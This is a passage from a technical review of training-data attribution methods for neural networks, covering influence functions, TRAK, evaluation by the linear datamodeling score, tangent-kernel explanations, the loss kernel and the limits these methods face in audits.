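Tsai and colleagues point out that this is a coefficient multiplied by a kernel. If the Hessian H were the identity matrix, the kernel would be the tangent kernel. The inverse Hessian corrects for curvature by giving less weight to directions in which the training loss rises steeply. Removing one example moves the parameters little in those directions because the rest of the data constrains them tightly.

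The correction can reverse the ranking of two training examples. Suppose H is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, and the test input's gradient is (10, 1). Training example A has gradient (10, −1) and example B has (5, 3). The tangent kernel values are 99 for A and 53 for B, but the correction changes them to 0 and 3.5. Example A resembles the test input only in a direction that nearly all the training data share.

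A network's Hessian may have no inverse, or may have negative curvature in some directions. Practitioners therefore usually replace it with the Gauss–Newton matrix, an average of the training examples' gradient products:

G = (1/n) Σ L''_i ∇f(x_i) ∇f(x_i)ᵀ

where L''_i is the second derivative of the loss with respect to the output. They then add λI, where λ is a small positive number, which makes the matrix invertible.

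### TRAK

TRAK, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies nearly the same formula to classifiers. The output is now the log-odds of the correct class, z = ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the network gives it. For cross-entropy loss, the derivative with respect to z is −(1 − p) and the second derivative is p(1 − p). Putting these into the influence formula gives

score of i = (1 − p_i) · ∇z(x)ᵀ (ΦᵀRΦ)⁻¹ ∇z(x_i)

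The rows of Φ are the training examples' gradients, and R is a diagonal matrix of the values p_i(1 − p_i). The matrix in the middle is n times the Gauss–Newton matrix. It is also close to a covariance matrix, because it measures how strongly the gradients' entries vary together across the training set. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) set out this equivalence in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*.

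TRAK mostly adds practical steps. It compresses the gradients with a random projection, which makes the matrix small enough to invert, and averages over several networks to reduce noise.

### How these estimates compare with exact deletion

Kernel ridge regression has an exact formula for the deletion effect, so it shows what an influence function leaves out. The label weight w_i(x) already contains the inverse matrix, and the influence estimate is

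w_i(x) (y_i − f(x_i))

The formula for the exact effect replaces the training error with the leave-one-out error, which is equivalent to dividing the estimate by 1 − w_i(x_i). The leverage, w_i(x_i), measures how much the model's prediction for an example depends on that example's own label.

In the earlier worked example, both training examples have a leverage of 0.725. The influence estimate for example 1 is 0.8125 × 0.275 = 0.223, but deleting it lowers the prediction by 0.8125. The estimate for example 2 is −0.014, and the true effect is −0.051. Both estimates are too small by a factor of 3.6, so the ranking is right. If one example had a leverage of 0.99 and another 0.1, the factors would be 100 and 1.1, and the ranking could easily be wrong.

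Unusual examples tend to have high leverage, so influence functions underestimate the effect of removing the examples that matter most. In a neural network, even the corrected formula is only approximate, because retraining changes the gradients it depends on.

### Measuring accuracy over random subsets

Most recent work evaluates attribution scores with the linear datamodeling score (LDS). Researchers draw many random subsets of the training data, each usually half the full set, and train networks on each subset. For each test input, they add up the scores of the examples in each subset and compute the rank correlation between these totals and the retrained networks' outputs. The LDS is the average of these correlations over the test inputs.

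The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests the scores of all training examples together, whereas a deletion test focuses on the highest-ranked examples. A random half of the data contains about half of any top-ten list, so a method could have a good LDS and still put the wrong examples in a short explanation. A careful evaluation would include both tests.

The measurement is also noisier than many published figures suggest. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) shows that random variation between training runs lowers the score by a predictable amount. The measured Pearson correlation is the true one divided by √(1 + r/R), where R is the number of runs per subset and r is the variance due to the seeds divided by the variance due to the subsets.

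Vary and colleagues estimated r from thousands of training runs. It was 3.43 for an image network on CIFAR-10, 0.39 for GPT-2 on encyclopedia text, and 0.19 for BERT on a question-answering task. With five runs per subset, a common choice, the CIFAR-10 correlation would be 77% of its true value and the BERT one 98%. Scores from different datasets are therefore hard to compare, though the noise lowers scores by the same proportion for methods tested on the same retrained networks. They estimated the noise from two runs per subset and corrected for it, which reproduced the usual five-run score with two to five times fewer retrainings.

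### Better inverses

The vector H⁻¹∇f(x) is the expensive part of an influence function. A popular approximation, EK-FAC, treats each layer separately and makes further simplifications for the convolutional layers common in image networks. The alternative is to start with a guess v and improve it repeatedly:

v ← v − a((G + λI)v − ∇f(x))

where a is a step size. The guess stops changing when (G + λI)v equals ∇f(x), which is the answer. But it settles slowly in directions of low curvature and may need thousands of steps.

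Wang, Nguyen and colleagues combine the two in a method called ASTRA, which multiplies each correction by the EK-FAC inverse and usually converges within 200 steps. They tested it on small regression and image networks, a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, and GPT-2, for which they fine-tuned 1,000 models to measure the true effects. ASTRA's LDS was around 0.5 in many settings for a single network and often about 0.6 for an average over several. The largest gain was on the ResNet-9, where the averaged version scored 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC.

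They also found that directions of low curvature matter a great deal. Removing these directions from the calculation reduced the LDS, and stopping the repeated corrections early has a similar effect because it acts like a larger λ. Few training examples have large gradients in these directions, which is probably why the directions help distinguish one example's effect from another's. Inaccurate inverses may partly explain older reports that influence functions fail on deep networks.

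*MAGIC* (2025), by Ilyas and Engstrom, does not assume that training has reached a minimum. It differentiates the final output with respect to the weight on each training example, through every step of training. By the standard measures, its predictions of the effects of changing the data are almost exact. Unlike the contributions along a training path described in the previous section, it includes, to first order, how an example altered later training steps. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains that one such derivative predicts how removing any subset of the training examples would affect a given test output. Each new test output needs its own derivative, which requires a lot of computation for a model with many users. MAGIC is probably the best choice for an analyst who has the full training set-up and a few important predictions to explain.

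### Choosing λ without retraining

The λ in G + λI has a large effect on the scores, and tuning it by LDS requires retraining many networks. In a survey of common methods, Wang, Deng and colleagues found that raising λ from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS of one version of influence functions. They also found that TRAK improved when its random projection kept more numbers per gradient, as long as λ was tuned at the same time. Previously, keeping more numbers had seemed to make TRAK worse.

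Their remedy uses only the trained network. Let F be the average product of the training examples' loss gradients, which is similar to G, and define

t_k = ∇f(x)ᵀ (F + λI)⁻ᵏ F ∇f(x)

The indicator is t₂ / √(t₁t₃), which lies between 0 and 1. It is near 1 when λ is so large that the curvature correction has almost no effect, and it falls when λ is small enough for the weakest directions to dominate. They choose the λ for which the indicator's average over some test inputs is closest to 0.5.

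They tried the rule in six settings, from logistic regression on digits to a ResNet-9 and a network that generates music. For both influence functions and TRAK, it generally gave a much better LDS than λ = 0, often close to the best possible. They chose the value 0.5 from experience, because their theorem compares the indicator with a second quantity that would require retraining to compute. They report that 0.4 or 0.6 works about as well.

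### When examples are redundant

Influence functions and TRAK score a group of examples by adding up its members' scores, which is inaccurate when the members are similar. For the ten identical copies described earlier, the effects of deleting each copy alone add up to 0.01, but removing all ten lowers the prediction by 0.990. When examples are added, the sum is too large instead. Adding one copy to an empty training set raises the prediction by 0.909, so the sum for two copies is 1.818, but adding both raises the prediction by only 0.952.

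According to *Integrated Influence* (2025), the error arises because deleting an example removes only the information unique to it, while the information it shares with others stays in the training set. A better inverse Hessian can't fix this, because the error comes from adding the scores. The error also can't be detected from the individual scores, since training sets with quite different joint effects can produce identical lists of them, as *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out.

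Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a term for each pair of examples. If u_i is H⁻¹∇ℓ_i, the estimated effect of removing a group on a test loss is the usual sum plus

(1/2n²) Σ u_iᵀ H_test u_j

where the sum runs over all pairs in the group, including each example with itself, and H_test is the Hessian of the test loss. The term is typically positive for similar examples with the same label and negative for similar examples with different labels.

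In tests on deliberately similar groups, the corrected estimate had the highest rank correlation with the true effects in all six combinations of dataset and model, which ranged from logistic regression to ResNet-9. It beat ordinary influence functions by up to 0.67. However, the correction depends entirely on the curvature of the quantity being explained. A kernel model's prediction is linear in its weights, so the correction would be zero for the ten copies. Analysts of kernel models should use the exact group formula instead.

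Heo and colleagues also used the term to choose fine-tuning data for the language model Llama-3.1-8B. From about 270,000 examples, they picked 5% for each of seven tasks. The average test score was 66.9, compared with 63.0 for random selection and 57.3 for ordinary influence functions. On school mathematics, ordinary influence functions scored 19 and random selection 47, so choosing the examples with the highest individual scores can be worse than choosing at random.

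#### Scoring a whole set

To compute the set score described earlier, Tailor and colleagues use a Gaussian process with the trained network's tangent kernel as a surrogate. If v is the variance of the surrogate's prediction at x, and v₋S is the variance after removing the set S, the score is

½ ln(v₋S / v)

Finding the best set of a given size would mean trying every combination, so the method builds the set one example at a time. In the version recommended for large datasets, each step adds the example that most reduces the remaining uncertainty about the test input x. Suppose two identical training examples each have a kernel value of 1 with x, and the noise variance is 0.1. Adding the first reduces the variance by 0.909, from 1 to 0.091. Adding the second would reduce it by only another 0.043, so the next example chosen may well be one less similar to x.

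The removal test used correctly classified test inputs: 100 each from CIFAR-10 and a clothing dataset, and 50 from a language task for BERT. It counted how many of these inputs the network got wrong after a chosen set of training examples was deleted and the network was retrained. The paper's methods did best on the clothing dataset. TRAK came very close to them on CIFAR-10, and influence functions with EK-FAC did better than them on the language task when the deleted set was small.

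All the methods could delete only training examples of the test input's own class. This kept a method from beating the others just by favouring that class, but it left opposing examples out of the test. The set score also can't show whether an example supports or opposes the prediction, because it depends on the inputs and not on the labels.

#### Kernels over sets of tasks

A different approach applies kernel regression to whole training sets. Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, represent each selection of tasks as a list of ones and zeros showing which tasks it includes. They fit a Gaussian kernel model to predict test performance from this list. Unlike a linear model, which gives each task a fixed effect, the kernel model can learn that two tasks help only in combination.

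Training a network for every selection would be too slow, so they estimate each result from the gradients of one starting network. In their tests the error of this approximation averaged between about 0.4% and 2.4%. These are the rank correlations with actual results:

| Method | Modular addition | Modular quadratic | Review sentiment | Coin flips | Robot tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.71 |
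| Linear model | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.76 |
| Kernel model | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.80 |

The arithmetic tests used a small transformer, and the sentiment and coin-flip tests used Qwen3-8B. In the Qwen3-8B tests, each "task" was an example in the prompt, so the sentiment and coin-flip columns don't concern training data. The gains are consistent but mostly modest. For modular addition, the kernel model's result varied by 0.12 between runs, as much as its lead over the linear model.

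Each term in this kernel model corresponds to a selection of tasks already tried, so Zhang and colleagues score a single task by averaging the model's predictions for random selections that include it. This average is easy to interpret, but it loses the interactions between tasks that the kernel model was meant to capture.

### Easier tests

Many papers use tests that need no retraining. A common one checks whether the top-ranked training examples have the same class as the test input. This is almost worthless as evidence of influence, because a method that picked random members of the predicted class would score perfectly whenever the prediction was right. A method that gave every image of a class the same explanation would also pass.

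Finding flipped labels is a more useful task, but, as with representer points, it mainly tests how well a score picks out badly fitted examples. A score that does well can help clean data. Wang, Deng and colleagues say that such application tests only partly measure attribution quality.

A better test is to plant a known cause in the training data. Tailor and colleagues added small patterns to 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and changed their labels, then looked for those images in the explanations of altered test images. Each test image had 50 to find. Their set score ranked all 50 in the top 50. Similarity between last-layer features found 98.5% of them, influence functions found 5.8%, and TRAK found 0.9%, which is no better than chance.

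Yet TRAK was the strongest of the existing methods in their CIFAR-10 removal test, ahead of last-layer similarity. The two tests therefore reward different things. One possible reason is that a network fits planted images almost perfectly, which makes their training errors, and so their influence scores, very small. The images are also redundant, since 49 others carry the same pattern. (The success of last-layer features here contrasts with their failure in Engel and colleagues' poisoning test, so neither result should count as a general rule.)

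Similar retrieval tests for language models check whether a method finds the documents that support a fact. A model may have learned a real fact from many places, including its earlier training, so the documents listed as support may not be the cause of its answer. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) avoids this problem by fine-tuning models on invented facts that appear only in known documents. Such a test can show that a method finds the source, but only retraining can show how much the answer would change if one of several documents with the same fact were missing.

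## What kernel contributions leave unexplained about neural networks

A list of kernel contributions doesn't show why a model treats certain training examples as similar to a new input. With a Gaussian kernel this hardly matters, because similarity depends only on distance and the modeller chose the length scale. In a neural network, training shapes the similarity, so the similarity also needs to be explained.

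### A lion in the snow

*Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the problem with the example of a trained network classifying a photograph of a lion in the snow. The network might treat the photograph as more similar to a training picture of a husky in the snow or to one of a lion in grass. The post suggests using the tangent kernel to find out which, but reports no test.

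The post mostly discusses the untrained network's kernel, which contains nothing learned about lions, so an analyst would need the trained network's kernel. Even that kernel only measures how far a small training step on one picture would move the output for another, which can differ from what the network uses to classify the picture.

A network with three parameters is enough to show the difference. Describe each picture by two numbers: x₁ is 1 for a lion and −1 for a husky, and x₂ is 2 for snow and −2 for grass. (The background gets larger numbers because it fills more of the picture.) The network is

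f(x) = a(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂)

Suppose the training set contains a husky in snow, a lion in grass and a husky in grass, with label 1 for lions and −1 for huskies. Training from very small weights leads to a = 1, b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 0. The output is then x₁, so the network classifies every picture correctly and ignores the background.

The gradient with respect to (a, b₁, b₂) is (x₁, x₁, x₂), which gives the tangent kernel

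k(x, x') = 2x₁x₁' + x₂x₂'

The lion in snow has a kernel value of 2 with the husky in snow and −2 with the lion in grass. The kernel groups pictures by background even though background has no effect on the output. A training step on the husky would change b₂, the background weight, which would change the output for every snowy picture.

Kernel regression with this kernel and a penalty close to zero gives these contributions for the lion in the snow:

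| Training picture | Kernel value | Coefficient | Kernel contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky in snow | 2 | −0.125 | −0.25 |
| Lion in grass | −2 | 0.125 | −0.25 |
| Husky in grass | −6 | −0.25 | 1.5 |
| Sum | | | 1 |

The surrogate is faithful here, since it matches the network on every possible input. Yet the only lion in the training set contributes negatively to the "lion" prediction, and the contribution from a husky in grass is larger than the prediction itself. The husky's large contribution reflects its importance in the training data. Without that example, animal and background would always change together, and the labels would not show which of them mattered. But a reader could hardly work that out from the list of contributions, or learn from it that the network ignores snow.

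A more direct test is to paste the same lion onto both backgrounds and compare the outputs. The kernel value is better suited to questions about further training, such as whether fine-tuning on huskies in snow would change the network's outputs for lions in snow.

### The argument over feature learning

In the comments on the post, one reader objected that the tangent kernel cannot explain feature learning or transfer learning, in which training on one task helps with another. A second reader agreed about transfer learning but doubted that a theory has to explain feature learning, arguing that Bayesian updating involves none. This reader said that a prior that generalised exactly as networks do would be a useful account of them even if nothing in it corresponded to their neurons.

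The first reader answered that researchers can examine the parts of a network and find neurons that detect curves or dogs' noses. Such neurons don't form in the lazy limit. Pretraining helps only because networks learn features, so it would be an odd coincidence if those features did nothing when a network trains on a single task. The second reader accepted that ordinary networks seem to generalise slightly better than infinitely wide ones, but thought a slightly better implicit prior could explain this.

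Much of the disagreement arises because the two have different uses in mind. If its forecasts were accurate, a description without internal parts would be enough to predict how often a network will be right about lions. It would not explain why the network called a particular lion a husky, because that depends on what the network detects. The remark about a slight advantage, however, is a factual claim that experiments have tested.

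### How much a fixed kernel misses

Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, compared a convolutional network with its own tangent kernels at telling dogs from horses in small synthetic images. As the number of training images n grew, the test error fell roughly in proportion to n^(−β), so a model with a larger β gains more from extra data. The last column of the table is calculated from β.

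| Model | Exponent β | Extra data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.307 | 10 times |
| Infinite-width tangent kernel | 0.213 | 26 times |
| The network's own tangent kernel before training | 0.185 | 42 times |

They compared exponents because a comparison at one dataset size can favor either the network or the kernel, and earlier comparisons of that kind had given mixed results. The network's exponent remained higher than the infinite-width kernel's when they varied the width, the learning rate and other training choices. It ranged from 0.262 to 0.333, while the kernel's stayed at about 0.21 or 0.22.

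With 4,000 training images, the error first fell as the network got wider, then rose towards the error of the infinite-width kernel. The rise was clearer in a second task, deciding whether the digit in a photograph of a house number is odd or even. So these networks approach the lazy regime as they widen, but work best well before reaching it. Vyas and colleagues don't claim that this holds for every dataset and architecture, and both of their main tasks have only two classes of small images.

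Earlier studies had reported that the kernel changes rapidly in the first few passes through the data and then settles. To measure when these changes happen, Vyas and colleagues took the kernel at many points during training, refitted it to the full training set each time, and recorded the test error. For about the first half-pass, the error hardly moved and the network behaved like its initial kernel. The error then fell along a straight line on a log-log plot until the network fitted more than 95% of its training images.

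The two accounts can be reconciled. A straight line on such a plot means that each doubling of training time reduces the error by the same proportion, so the improvement per step slows down. But the kernel keeps improving long after the first few passes, so an analyst who computes it early will explain a model noticeably different from the final one.

*A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* (Barzilai, October 2026) supports the same conclusion with a proof. Earlier proofs that learned features can beat fixed ones each assumed a particular distribution of inputs, but this one does not. The inputs consist of m blocks of m² bits, and the label is positive if at least one block has certain bits set to required values. A linear model over a fixed list of features needs at least 2^(cm) of them to represent every rule of this kind, where c is a constant. A two-layer network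 learns any such rule, whatever the input distribution, in time about 2^(m^(2/3)), ignoring constant and logarithmic factors in the exponent.

The advantage eventually exceeds any polynomial, but only for enormous problems. If every unstated constant is 1, it begins when m is in the tens of millions. The result also covers only feature lists of a manageable length, so it doesn't directly rule out a kernel with infinitely many features, such as the Gaussian. It does show that, in principle, learned features can have this advantage without any special property of the data.

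Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) review the theory of tangent kernels in *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks*. They similarly conclude that a theory with a fixed kernel cannot address feature learning, though they still regard kernel regression as a good account of sufficiently wide networks.

### What a trained kernel recovers

These objections may apply only to kernels fixed before training, since a kernel computed afterwards contains the learned features. Experiments partly support this. Vyas and colleagues trained a network on n images, then fitted the trained network's kernel to the same images, and its test accuracy was close to the network's. Fitting the kernel to n new images gave nearly the same result. This justifies using the trained kernel for a surrogate, although similar accuracy is only weak evidence that the surrogate is faithful to the network.

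A network's kernel can still depend on the data late in training. Kernels from networks trained on more images gave better predictions, even when every kernel was fitted to only 500 images, and the gains continued up to about a million training images for the network. Kernels were also taken after training on 16,000 images and on a larger set (64,000 in the paper's text, 32,000 in a caption), then fitted to training sets of increasing size. Their error fell with exponents of 0.103 and 0.097, respectively. The improvement was probably slow partly because these kernels start with a low error and have less left to gain, but neither improved as fast as a network whose kernel could keep improving.

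The training set therefore has two roles. It shapes the kernel and supplies the examples that are fitted using that kernel. Kernel contributions credit examples only for the second role. The training procedure in Barzilai's proof separates the roles by using different examples for each. One batch changes the hidden layer in a single step, and fresh examples then train only the output layer. In the proof, a useful hidden unit comes to count a particular set of bits, and a few positive examples from the first batch determine which bits. A sum of last-layer contributions would divide the learned part of the output among the fresh examples and assign none of it to the first batch.

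Summing contributions over all of training, as in the path-kernel formula, only partly solves this. The first batch gets credit for the change in output during its own step, but not for how the features it created affected later examples' contributions. Retraining without the batch would measure both effects together.

In *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025) argue more boldly that networks learn features even in the lazy regime. They are responding to an earlier study in which word representations from an infinitely wide lazy network were useless for solving analogies. That network had one hidden layer and no nonlinearity, and its inputs gave every pair of different words a similarity of zero. With two hidden layers and rectified linear units, they argue, the representations become related. Each unit changes very little during training, but the change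 across the whole layer is significant.

Their experiment trained such a network on a sample of text at two widths:

| Change in the last hidden layer | Width 10,000 | Width 30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | 4.90 | 10.56 |
| Single unit with the largest change | 0.096 | 0.138 |

The layer did move, but the lower row is a problem for the argument. In the lazy regime, a single unit should change less as the width grows, but here it changed more. The networks may not have been in that regime, at least with the training settings used.

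They also prove that the inner product of two inputs' last-layer features changes during training when the last hidden layer stays finite and the others become infinitely wide. This is correct, but the change is small relative to the inner product. If the layer has N units with activations of about 1, the inner product is roughly N, while lazy training changes it by an amount that stays near 1 as N grows. The tangent kernel divides the inner product by N, so the change disappears from the kernel. The argument does show that "no feature learning" is too sweeping a description of lazy networks, since small changes add up to everything they learn, though which inputs they treat as similar stays nearly fixed.

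### Looking inside the kernel

If the similarity is learned, the next step is to find out what it consists of. The tangent kernel is a sum over parameters, so one can compute each layer's share separately. Lin shows that each share has a simple form. For a layer that multiplies its incoming activations r(x) by a weight matrix, the share is

(r(x) · r(x')) (g(x) · g(x'))

where g(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the result of that multiplication. Two inputs count as similar at a layer when the activations entering it are alike and the output also responds to the layer's result in a similar way. This narrows down where in the network a similarity arises, but not what it is about.

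#### Patterns across the examples

Eigenvectors give a more detailed breakdown. The Gram matrix can be written as

k(x_i, x_j) = Σ μ_m v_m(i) v_m(j)

where each eigenvector v_m assigns one number to every example, and the eigenvalue μ_m says how much that pattern counts. If one pattern were positive for snowy pictures and negative for grassy ones, an analyst could see how much of the similarity between the lion and the husky came from snow.

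The LessWrong post plotted these patterns for a network whose inputs were evenly spaced points on an interval, and most of them were sine waves. It concluded that the theory had little to offer on questions such as whether a network is deceptive, because nobody knows how to express an idea like deception in sine waves. A commenter pointed out that inputs with this kind of symmetry should be expected to produce sine waves. Other data could give more meaningful patterns.

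Lin began with networks whose workings researchers already knew. One had a single hidden layer and learned to add two numbers a and b modulo 29, keeping only the remainder after division by 29. Such a network represents numbers with sines and cosines at various frequencies. The eigenvalues fell sharply after the first 56 eigenvectors, and again after the next 56. The first group matched waves in a and in b, and the second matched waves in a + b and a − b. On a scale where 28 is a perfect match, the first group scored 27.54 for waves in a and the second scored 26.53 for waves in a + b. Random directions scored about 1.8.

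The second group of eigenvectors came to match its waves during training, fastest around when the network suddenly began to solve sums it had not been trained on. This is good evidence that the kernel reflects what the network learned. But the first group was there before training, because it comes from how the inputs encode the two numbers. A clear pattern among the leading eigenvectors is therefore not by itself a sign of learning.

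A small transformer trained on the same kind of sum uses only a few frequencies, which vary from run to run. In the main run, the leading eigenvectors of the last layer matched waves in a + b at the right frequencies almost perfectly, scoring 3.97 out of 4. The match was looser in some other runs, including one where the transformer reached a test accuracy of only 67% and scored 4.36 out of 8.

In the test on Gemma-3-270M described earlier, where nobody knows the true features, Lin computed 25 eigenvectors for each of the 18 layers, using one weight matrix per layer. Lin chose the best eigenvector for each grammatical label on half of the passages and tested it on the other half. The baseline used the principal components of the model's activations in the same way. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the eigenvectors scored 0.994 for nouns, against 0.964 for the baseline, and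 0.758 against 0.717 for determiners such as "the". They scored lower than the baseline only on third-person forms, with 0.841 against 0.859. Most of the margins are small, and the passages came from very simple children's stories.

A strong pattern in the kernel may also have no influence on the output. In the three-parameter network, the Gram matrix for all four combinations of animal and background has two patterns with nonzero eigenvalues. The eigenvalue is 16 for background and 8 for animal, although the background does not affect the network's output. To show that a network uses a pattern, a researcher has to intervene on the pattern and see whether the output changes.

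#### The loss kernel

In *The Loss Kernel*, Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) instead measure the similarity of two inputs by how much their losses tend to rise and fall together as a trained network's parameters change. They perturb the parameters at random, keeping the training loss low, and record the loss on each input. The kernel is the covariance of the two losses over many perturbations, and they usually convert it to a correlation.

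For small disturbances, this is close to kernels met earlier. If S is the covariance matrix of the disturbances, then to first order

cov(ℓ(z), ℓ(z')) ≈ ∇ℓ(z)ᵀ S ∇ℓ(z')

When the training loss is roughly quadratic around the trained parameters, S is approximately (βH + γI)⁻¹, where H is the Hessian of the training loss, β sets how strongly the sampling avoids high loss, and γ sets how strongly it pulls the parameters back to their trained values. Influence functions use this same similarity. Sampling avoids inverting the Hessian and can capture effects that the quadratic approximation misses.

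The first test of the method used a two-layer transformer trained on both addition and division modulo 97. Addition and division problems fell into separate clusters, and the covariances between the two groups were close to zero. Problems that divide zero by another number, whose answer is always zero, formed their own small cluster.

They then applied it to Inception-v1, an image classifier, using 10,000 photographs from ImageNet. ImageNet takes its 1,000 classes from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy. The network was trained only on the separate classes, yet the kernel largely followed the hierarchy. Animals were separated from objects, with fruit and vegetables in between, and dogs, primates and birds had their own smaller regions. An untrained network showed no such structure. During training, the broad divisions appeared before the finer ones.

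The lists of most similar pictures were less tidy. A fluffy coat was similar to fluffy animals, and some other matches involved colour, circular shapes or a white background. The question about the lion was meant to uncover these kinds of similarity, and the kernel shows that they exist. But a person still has to look at the pictures and guess what they have in common, and a fluffy coat and a fluffy dog might share more than their texture.

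Adam and colleagues point out that the kernel shows correlation, not causation, and that the results depend on the sampling settings, especially γ. They leave language models to future work. Computing the ImageNet kernel took three hours on four A100 graphics processors. The method also doesn't divide a prediction among training examples, so it can supplement a list of contributions but not replace one.

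### Limits for an auditor

An auditor often has to judge an explanation that someone else produced, for a network whose training the auditor did not control. In that case, even a correct calculation can mislead in several ways.

#### Kernels that agree on predictions and disagree on examples

A surrogate can match the network's outputs exactly on the whole training set with any kernel whose Gram matrix is invertible, so a good fit to the training data is no reason to prefer one kernel over another.

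Testing on new inputs narrows the choice but may not settle it. The three-parameter network also has a last-layer kernel, x₁x₁', which comes from the parameter a alone. Kernel regression with this kernel gives f(x) = x₁ too, so both surrogates agree with the network, and with each other, on every input. Their explanations of the lion in the snow are completely different:

| Training picture | Tangent kernel | Last-layer kernel |
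|---|---|---|
| Husky in snow | −0.25 | 0.33 |
| Lion in grass | −0.25 | 0.33 |
| Husky in grass | 1.5 | 0.33 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 |

Retraining can distinguish between these columns, although no measure of faithfulness can. If someone deletes the husky in grass and refits the surrogates, the tangent-kernel surrogate's prediction drops from 1 to −0.33, while the last-layer surrogate still predicts 1. Retraining the network itself from very small weights without that example gives −0.6, so the tangent kernel's prediction is closer in this case.

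In larger networks the choice of kernel is rarely so clear. In Engel and colleagues' tests on ResNet18, the trace kernel and a kernel built from features in many layers had almost the same rank correlation with the network, but they could still highlight different images. An auditor can compare the rankings from two or three kernels that fit about equally well. Examples near the top of every ranking deserve more trust than those near the top of only one, though kernels from the same network may share mistakes.

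#### Unusual inputs

Audits often concern unusual cases, such as an accident or an attack, and a surrogate that matches the network well on ordinary test data may fail on them. Engel and colleagues' surrogates, for instance, matched a poisoned network less closely than a clean one.

Sometimes the failure follows from how the kernel is constructed. If every pixel value in an image is multiplied by ten, a network of rectified linear units without bias terms produces logits ten times as large, so it becomes far more confident. The gradients also become ten times as long, but their directions stay the same, so a kernel with cosine normalisation keeps the same values and the surrogate's output doesn't change. The explanation would be identical for both images, although the network's probabilities might be quite different.

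The simplest precaution is to compare the network's output with the surrogate's on the input being explained. If they differ, the contributions explain a prediction that the network did not make. If they agree, the match could still be a coincidence at that input, so a further check is to make a few small changes to the input and see whether both outputs change in the same way.

#### Missing training data

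Anyone with the network's parameters can compute a kernel value for any two inputs, but a contribution also needs a coefficient, and each coefficient belongs to a particular training example. A developer may have kept the training data private, deleted it, or lost track of which version the network was trained on.

An auditor could instead fit a surrogate to a substitute for the training data, using the network's own outputs as targets. The surrogate might imitate the network well, but its kernel contributions would come from examples that played no part in training. Those contributions can show what the network treats as similar, but not where it learned something or whether its training used copyrighted or private material.

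Lin's method has an advantage when access to the training data is limited, because it needs only a set of inputs to compare. The loss kernel needs enough data like the original training set to keep the training loss low during sampling. If only part of the training set is available, the contributions of the missing examples are left out, and one of the few signs of this is a total that falls short of the model's output. A surrogate fitted only to the available examples doesn't show this shortfall, because its contributions always add up to its own output.

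#### Computations with several steps

Some predictions depend on a series of intermediate results. One example is the transformer in Lin's arithmetic experiment, whose method is known. To add a = 17 and b = 20 modulo 29, it converts both numbers to sines and cosines at a few frequencies and combines these into sines and cosines of a + b. For each possible answer c, it then adds up values of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/29) over the frequencies k. The total is highest when c is 8, the correct answer.

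A list of training examples for this prediction might well include 3 + 5 and 10 + 27, which also give 8, since the last layer's kernel groups problems by their sum. The list is informative, but it would also be consistent with a network that had memorised a table of sums and grouped the entries by answer. It doesn't show the waves or frequencies the network uses, or the order in which the network combines them. Researchers worked out how the network adds by studying its weights and activations.

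Kernel contributions can help explain a multi-step computation once some other method has found its steps. The path-kernel formula works for the activation of a unit inside the network as well as for the output, so an analyst who knows which unit carries an intermediate result could trace the growth of that unit's activation to particular training examples, then do the same for the next step.
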